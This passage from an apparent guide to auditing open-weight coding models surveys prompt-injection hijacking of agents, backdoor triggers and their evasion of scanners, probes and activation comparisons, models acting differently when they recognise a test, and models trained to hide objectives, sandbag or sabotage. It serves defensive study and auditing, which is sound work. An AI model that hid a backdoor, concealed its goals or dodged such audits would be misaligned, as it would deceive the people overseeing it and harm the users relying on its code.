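The company needs a fixed test set so that it can compare one audit with the next. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added questions to its test of Chinese political bias. It then had to warn readers that its scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, were not directly comparable with those in its previous report.

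The company also needs a private test set, so that nobody outside could have trained a model to pass it. It can compare the results with earlier ones or with those of the approved version of the model. Before it sees any results, the company should decide how large a difference counts as a failure and what happens after one, because people find it easy to explain away a disappointing score. For example, the agent might lose permission to change payment code until an engineer finds the cause.

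### Measuring change, and judging a model alone

In a comparative audit, the company runs the same tests, with the same settings, on a new version and a reference model. It only has to judge whether the new version does worse, without setting a standard for how secure code should be. But if poisoned training data put a fault into the original model, both versions will have it and the comparison will show no difference.

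Judging a model on its own, rather than against an earlier version, can reveal a fault that was there from the start. This requires an outside standard, such as a rule that no more than 1% of the agent's login code may contain an exploitable flaw, and someone has to justify that threshold.

Settings can distort either kind of audit. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another open-weight Chinese model, scores on the mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without the developer's recommended prompt. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model, so it first reproduced the developer's published results on two benchmarks to rule out a configuration error or serious damage from compression. The coding company could run the same check on its own compressed copy, which would catch a botched conversion but not a backdoor.

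### What to test in an agent

| Area | What the tester does | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and political bias | Asks questions with known answers, and raises disputed topics from opposing sides | False claims, or better help for one side |
| Refusals | Sends harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Help with the harmful ones, or refusal of the harmless ones |
| Malicious instructions | Hides instructions in emails, documents or code that the agent reads | The agent follows them |
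| Security of code | Sets tasks that have a tempting but insecure solution, then attacks the finished code | An exploitable flaw |
| Tool calls | Gives the agent a task and simulated tools, and records every call | A call that the task did not need, such as an upload |

Testers have to check what the agent did as well as what it reported, because the OpenHands agent with the poisoned template added a malicious link and never mentioned it.

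Tests that use malicious instructions go out of date quickly. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest known attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks the testers had held back. In a separate test of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. An audit that tries each old attack only once can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

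### When to test

The company should test a model when it arrives, before the agent gets real permissions. It should repeat the tests after each update or conversion of the model, including compression, a new adapter, a new chat template or a new version of the software that runs it.

Regular testing matters most for a hosted model, which the provider can change without notice. For a model on the company's own server, comparing digests takes less work than testing and reveals any change to the files. If the files have not changed, repeating the same tests would mostly measure random variation, although a change in the running software or in the copy of the model in memory could still affect the results. The company should also add new tests as researchers discover new attacks.

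### How many tests are enough

Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attacker whose coding agent adds security flaws so rarely that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Suppose the company's approved model leaves an exploitable flaw in 2% of tasks and an altered one does so in 3%. The number of tests needed on each version is

> (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

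The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. Dividing by the square of the difference means that small changes take far more tests to detect. With 200 tests per version, the company would expect four flaws from the approved model and six from the altered one, a difference that chance could easily produce. A jump from 2% to 10% would take only about 135 tests per version to detect.

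Giving both versions of the model the same tasks can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the altered model fails every task the original failed plus another 1% of the total, and about 800 tasks are enough. An agent's work varies from one run to the next, so the reduction will usually be smaller.

A fault with a trigger needs a different calculation. If a fraction *p* of the test inputs activates the fault, and the fault then always shows, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is

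> (1 − *p*)^*n*

To bring this down to 5%, the company needs about 3/*p* tests. Suppose the agent weakens the login system only in projects for one client, and that client accounts for one in 200 of the test tasks. Then *p* is 0.5% and the company needs about 600 tests. If the flaw appeared in only 19% of that client's tasks, a rate taken from the poisoned template on Qwen3-8B, the company would need about 3,200. Both figures assume that the testers recognise the flaw when they see it.

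After 600 tests without a fault, the company can be fairly confident that the fault affects less than 0.5% of tasks like the ones it tested. But if the trigger is an odd phrase that none of the tests contains, the tests can't expose the fault, and running more of the same kind won't help. The company would then need methods that search for hidden triggers, such as backdoor scanners.

### US government tests of Chinese models

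CAISI has published some of the most detailed audits of open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' services.

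Agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a private hijacking test that hid four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. It picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured that attack on another, so a lucky result in the first set couldn't inflate the score. None of the public attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but less well than the American closed ones. In the refusal tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of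 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose.

These results are evidence of weaknesses, not of tampering, because a developer that put less effort into security training could get the same scores. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The low odds of a test hitting a rare trigger support that warning, but they apply equally to models from any country.

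Some critics doubt that CAISI is neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI finds a growing one. The DeepSeek announcement doesn't ease these doubts, since it quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". These are reasons to be cautious about CAISI's conclusions, but they don't make its measurements wrong. Outsiders can repeat only the public tests, so they have to trust CAISI's results on the private ones.

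### Leaked test sets

Private tests exist because public ones leak into training data, sometimes by accident. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, put the gap at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 74% to Anthropic's Opus 4.6's 79% on a public programming benchmark, but 44% to 60% on CAISI's private one.

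Leaked questions could explain part of that difference. But the two benchmarks test different skills, and DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests that suited its model, so the figures don't establish that it trained on the answers.

Leaks matter even more when someone is tampering on purpose, because an attacker who obtains the coding company's fixed test set can train the altered model to behave perfectly on it. The private set guards against this only while it stays private, and the company reveals the questions to a hosting provider as soon as it sends them. The company should therefore keep replacing the private tests it uses on hosted models, and run each new test on the reference model at the same time so that results remain comparable.

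### Political bias and disputed neutrality

CAISI measures one kind of political bias by counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but 7% in English, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of the bias.

Bias doesn't always carry over to derived models. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it (trained to imitate it) said the evidence showed that they existed. A company that uses a derived model has to test that model itself, because results for the original may not apply.

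Developers have published their own tests of bias in American politics. In October 2025, OpenAI described a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of bias. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for help, in which the two requests in each pair took opposing political sides. An AI grader judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. Two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Both companies graded their own products by definitions they had written.

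People have good reasons to disagree about the definitions. Anthropic's test rewards equal treatment, which is a sensible aim in disputes about values but a poor one when one side's factual claim is false. CAISI's test depends on which statements American officials consider inaccurate or misleading.

Comparing a model with its earlier version avoids much of this argument. If a model's answers about one government shift sharply after an update that was supposed to improve its coding, the company should investigate, whatever it thinks a neutral answer would be. The company still faces the argument when it has to decide whether the original model was acceptable.

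### Automated auditors

Writing thousands of realistic tests by hand takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. In Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and the tools to test a target model. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse.

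Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 scenarios, each run with two different auditors. This produced 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. If each transcript counts as an independent test, 362 are enough to reliably detect a rise in the rate of bad behaviour from 2% to about 6%, but far too few to detect a rise to 3%. Petri is better suited to finding kinds of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

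The latest version, Petri 3.0, works with Bloom, a tool that examines a single behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company can see the results as neutral.

Because the auditor improvises, its instructions can affect the score as much as the target does. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on two coding models with different background material for the auditor, usually 20 times per combination. They tested for reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. In one case, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of that effect remained when the auditor received only the summary of a related research paper. In another case, giving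 the auditor a real codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

The target models were the same throughout, so a company that improved its auditor between two audits could easily mistake the change in results for tampering. To avoid this, it should keep the auditor, the judge and their instructions fixed. When it has to change one of them, it should rerun the audit on the reference model too.

### Errors by the judge

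Slater and colleagues' three judges agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High raw agreement can also mislead when the behaviour is rare. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested an automatic detector for whether an agent had really checked its work. One of the paper's authors reviewed the agent's work and answered no in 75 of 81 cases, so a detector that always answered no would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. After allowing for chance, the detector's agreement was only 0.29. In a further check, human annotators agreed with each other no better.

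Humans aren't a perfect standard for checking judges. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares a human's verdicts with those of a judge that looks for agents changing files when they should only be answering a question. The two agreed in seven of ten cases, but the researchers decided that the human had misread the scoring rules. They also warn that ten cases are too few to estimate the error rate accurately.

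Errors by the judge make small changes much harder to detect. Suppose the coding company's judge catches 80% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound code. If the real flaw rate rose from 2% to 3%, the measured rate would rise from 6.5% to 7.25%, and the company would need almost 18,000 tests per version instead of 3,800 to detect the change. It would do better to run the code and try to exploit it than to rely on another model's opinion.

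### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that a situation is artificial and behave better than it would in real use. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic measured this from what the models wrote in their reasoning and had no firm evidence of how the changes affected awareness the models didn't express.

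More realistic test scenarios can improve models' scores without clearly improving the models. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new scenarios, apparently because Anthropic had made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and the models missed them.

Audits are more realistic when they use real material instead of invented material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well an audit passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the target cheated. An add-on called Dish goes further and runs the target inside a real agent program, where, according to Meridian Labs, it sees the same system prompt and tool definitions as in production.

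An attacker could train a tampered model to behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, such as a fictional company or an empty repository. The coding company's best response is probably to replay its own past tasks in the software it actually uses, with dummy credentials and no connection to live systems. Even this could fail if the model detects that the credentials are fake.

### Following up a failed audit

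If a company tests 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, every audit has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each behaviour would bring the overall chance back to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would then take about 7,300 tests instead of 3,800.

Retesting often takes less work. If a behaviour fails at the 5% level, the company can run a fresh set of tests on that behaviour alone and act only if it fails again. Chance alone would produce two failures in a row about once in 400 tries, but a real change could be missed if it passed the second round. After a single dangerous failure, such as the agent sending a password to an unknown server, the company should suspend the agent and investigate without waiting for statistical evidence.

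After a confirmed failure, the company should go back to the last approved package and compare the digests of every file. It should also rerun the reference model on the current software. If the reference does just as badly, the likely cause is the software or the test. If only the new version does worse, the cause is probably in its package, and the engineers can swap the adapter, template and weights back one at a time until the behaviour disappears. That would show which part to investigate, but they would still need the approval records to find out whether somebody had tampered with it.

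## Searching for behaviour hidden on purpose

When an attacker chooses a secret trigger, the coding company has almost no chance of finding it by luck. BadEngram's trigger was six tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^6, or 10^30, sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 3 × 10^16 years.

An auditor who has the model's files can study its weights and internal calculations as well as its answers. Training can leave copies of the poisoned examples in the weights, and a trigger can disturb the calculations in recognisable ways. Sometimes the auditor can also compare the model with a trusted copy.

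### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for someone in the company's position. It needs the model's files but no trusted original, and the user doesn't have to know the trigger. It exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

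1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model fills in the rest and often reproduces a whole training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for picking tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a loss, which should be low for a real trigger.
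4. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The loss in the third step adds up three measurements, each with its own multiplier:

> loss = attention from the question to the candidate + unpredictability of the answer + log probability of the model's usual answer

Attention is the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the question's tokens drew little on the trigger. The trigger also made the model's answer more predictable and its usual answer less likely.

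The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. When the scanner missed a model, it had usually failed to isolate the trigger from the repeated text or ranked the trigger too low.

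It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test, but that is too few models to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, scanning everything Hugging Face hosts would flag more than 30,000 clean models.

Many triggers are less exact than their makers intended, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the attacker's could also activate the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. A carelessly made backdoor is therefore easier to find than the figure of 10^30 suggests. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

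The fourth step also requires a measure of bad behaviour. The researchers looked for the fixed sentence by measuring how similar the answers were, and for the insecure code by using a code-security checker. A backdoor that makes an agent upload passwords would need another measure, so the user has to guess roughly what kind of harm to look for.

Some backdoors may leave too little memorised text to reveal them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. An attacker who edits a model's computational graph, as in ShadowLogic, uses no poisoned examples, so the model has none to repeat.

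The scanner is also designed to find fixed phrases, but an attacker might choose a topic or a date as the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to a trigger defined by its meaning. They looked for changes to the model's internal state that would cause the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger by rewarding correct guesses.

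### Classifiers that read activations

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates at each layer while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict what the model is about to do. The usual form is a weighted sum:

> score = *w*₁ × activation₁ + *w*₂ × activation₂ + … + constant

The researcher finds the weights *w* from labelled examples, then chooses a score above which the probe raises an alarm.

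In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the Sleeper Agents models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random input that set off the backdoor would score higher than a random input that didn't more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked despite being trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger.

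A probe's false-alarm rate depends on where the user sets the threshold, so it can't be read from the AUROC alone. Suppose the company's probe catches 99% of triggered steps and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If the agent takes 100,000 steps a month and an attacker triggers one of them, the engineers would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one.

The probe also can't detect anything until the trigger appears in the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probes unrealistic for scanning a downloaded model because the auditor would need prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes make more sense for monitoring a working agent. The company runs its own server, so it can read the activations at every step and could hold any high-scoring tool call for review.

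The evidence comes from models whose makers inserted the backdoors and knew when they would activate. Other model families might not show the same pattern, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train the model to evade it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

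> activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training pushes the strengths of nearly all the directions to zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out its meaning from the texts that give it a high strength. An auditor might then notice that a feature for, say, "weak encryption" is active when the agent works on one client's code.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied the method to harmless backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A fixed trigger made the models continue English text in French or German. Features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with near-perfect F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features could suppress the change of language, and activating some of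 them could cause it without the trigger.

An engineer who found a feature that responds to a trigger could therefore switch that feature off and leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers beforehand and used them to choose the features. Their work helps explain how a backdoor operates, but it doesn't show that an auditor could have found one.

### Auditing games

Researchers run auditing games to test whether people can find a hidden behaviour without being told what it is. One team trains the behaviour into a model, and other teams investigate the model.

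*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The organisers invented 52 flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this aim when questioned.

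Of the four teams that investigated, the three that had the weights and a sample of the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the invented flaws. The fastest used a sparse autoencoder, but the organisers later found that a simpler search for text with similar meaning would also have worked. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of training data than for any method of reading a model's internals. The data also stated the flaws explicitly, which probably made the task easier than a real audit. None of the four teams had exactly the same access as the coding company, which has the weights of its base model but no training data.

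*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, in which the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The models' answers alone were again not enough to detect it. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The game had ten models and one team of investigators, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

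Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who reviewed the auditor's results classified all five models correctly within two hours, which random guessing would do one time in 32.

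The automated auditor's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A company that runs automated audits should also read its worst-scoring transcripts, because a backdoor that rarely activates will hardly affect an average.

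The saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, and they sometimes sabotaged coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. The result is therefore encouraging for detecting obvious sabotage, but it is weak evidence about backdoors that someone has tried to conceal.

### AuditBench

Games with human investigators are hard to repeat because the players learn the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead, to investigate 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or writing code that cheats on tests, and was trained not to admit it. The agent investigates a model with a set of tools, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

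| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a forced opening, with prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

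The three best tools didn't use the model's activations, but they required more control over its input than many hosted services allow. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped with one group of models that was biased against AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs instead of one, but other tools did better even on that group.

The behaviour most like a backdoor was a tendency to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no tool that read or changed the model's activations helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked for Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Microsoft's scanner also works by getting a model to reproduce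 what it saw in training.

A useful tool did not always make the agent more successful. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simpler version of text continuation, the agent never used it. When the researchers altered a model's activations to encourage honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to disclose the behaviour. An attacker would presumably use the harder kind. AuditBench also contains no models without hidden behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would report hidden behaviour that isn't there.

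### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Better tools might raise these rates, but cryptography sets a limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can make some backdoors undetectable. Their proofs cover classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and don't directly apply to chatbots. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Someone receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and runs any test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if

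> | P(test gives "backdoored" for the backdoored model) − P(test gives "backdoored" for the honest one) | ≤ a negligible amount

so the test is practically no better than guessing. The negligible amount shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses a longer secret key.

The first result shows how an attacker can hide misbehaviour from a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the model, which misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. The attacker can use the private key to make as many of these trigger inputs as they like. A tester could find one only by forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The construction works for any classifier, but it isn't guaranteed to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights.

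The second result holds even when the tester can see everything, including the weights and training data, but only for particular training methods, known as learning over random features. In these methods, the model first passes the input through a layer of random weights that never change, and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data but secretly picks "random" weights that contain a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the attacker's secret can distinguish those weights from random ones.

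Developers don't train large language models this way, so the second result doesn't prove that the company's model could hide a backdoor from every examination of its weights. But it does rule out a test that works on every kind of model.

Later research deals more directly with language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains that Draguns and colleagues put a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024. In 2025, Christiano and colleagues showed that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can choose exactly what function the model computes. In both cases the attacker needs far more control over the model than they would get by slipping documents into a training set.

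### Why poisoned data can't hide a trigger in this way

Kaneko's own result concerns that weaker attacker. He considers backdoors in which the model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs for the attacker's response and others for a normal one. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender can use the same training to learn it.

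Suppose a backdoor installed by poisoning activates on 95% of triggered inputs and 1% of others. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could repeat the training and get a detector with similar error rates. If no efficient method can learn which inputs are triggered, the attacker can't install the backdoor by poisoning either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights matched the theory. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as both got more examples. When learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

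To train a detector for the trigger, the defender needs examples that resemble the attacker's, correctly labelled to show which contain the trigger. An auditor inspecting a new download has no such examples. But if the coding company discovers that its agent has been weakening login checks, it can label the affected steps, add ordinary ones and train a detector on both. It could then search the agent's old logs for other cases. It would probably start with too few examples for a precise detector, but the engineers could still use a rough one to decide which logs to read first.

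The proof doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the randomness used in training, edit weights directly, or design the training inputs around a secret key. It also doesn't address whether an auditor can tell that a model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It is sometimes possible to get rid of a backdoor without knowing where it is. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for certain problems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input *x*, because then, for any *r*,

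> *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

The user picks *r* at random, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If *x* contains a trigger, the random shift scrambles it before the model receives it. Repeating this with different values of *r* lets the user discard occasional wrong answers. The user doesn't need the weights or any evidence that a backdoor exists.

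The proof only holds if the correct answers closely follow a known kind of mathematical pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function. Nobody has found such a pattern for writing code, so the company can't scramble a programming request, collect the answers and recombine them into a correct program.

For language models, the alternative is further training, which isn't guaranteed to work. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors from the Sleeper Agents models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite this. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger to use this method. But a company that can't find a backdoor also can't directly test whether the training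 removed it.

### What a trusted original adds

The undetectability proofs assume that the tester has no approved copy of the model to compare with. If the coding company has one, a digest shows whether its file has changed, however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. Comparing the two files piece by piece can then locate the change, as it did for the six tensors that Fogel and colleagues altered.

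After restoring the original model, the company would still want to know what the alteration did, and the location of the change sometimes helps. For example, in the version of BadEngram that changed rows of the memory table, an investigator could run short token sequences through the memory's fixed formula to find those that lead to the altered rows. These sequences should reveal parts of the trigger. In most models, a list of changed weights gives no such clue.

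Comparison gets harder when some of the changes are legitimate, as in a fine-tuned or compressed copy. *AuditBench* cites work from 2025 in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. This method could expose an adapter sold as a coding aid that was also trained on something else.

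Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that can tolerate ordinary differences between two models. The auditor takes a clean public model and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. This removes most of the harmless differences. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then tries a much wider range of prompts and calculates for each one

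> score = size of the difference between the two models' activations, added up over all layers

The method needs both sets of weights, but the clean model doesn't have to be the suspect's exact original.

The researchers tested it on 12 models, eight of which had backdoors, using 518 groups of ten prompts. One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored nearly three above. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at it.

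For all eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant prompts higher than a random order would. The researchers give no detection or false-alarm rates because the output is a ranked list for a person to read. Every model, clean or not, has 26 groups of prompts in its top 5%, so the auditor has to decide whether any of them points to a real problem. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which may have made the results look better than they would in practice.

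Haselhorst and colleagues then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. With the mildest evasion they tried, the backdoor fired on 43% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, and misfired on 6% to 8% of other prompts. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to ninth or 31st. They reasonably conclude that evasion weakens the backdoor, but an attacker who needs only one success might accept a rate of 48%. The misfires would be a bigger problem for the attacker, because ordinary users would notice them.

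The method works best when the trigger has a meaning, because related prompts then score highly too. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, so the auditor would probably have to test the string itself to find it. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.
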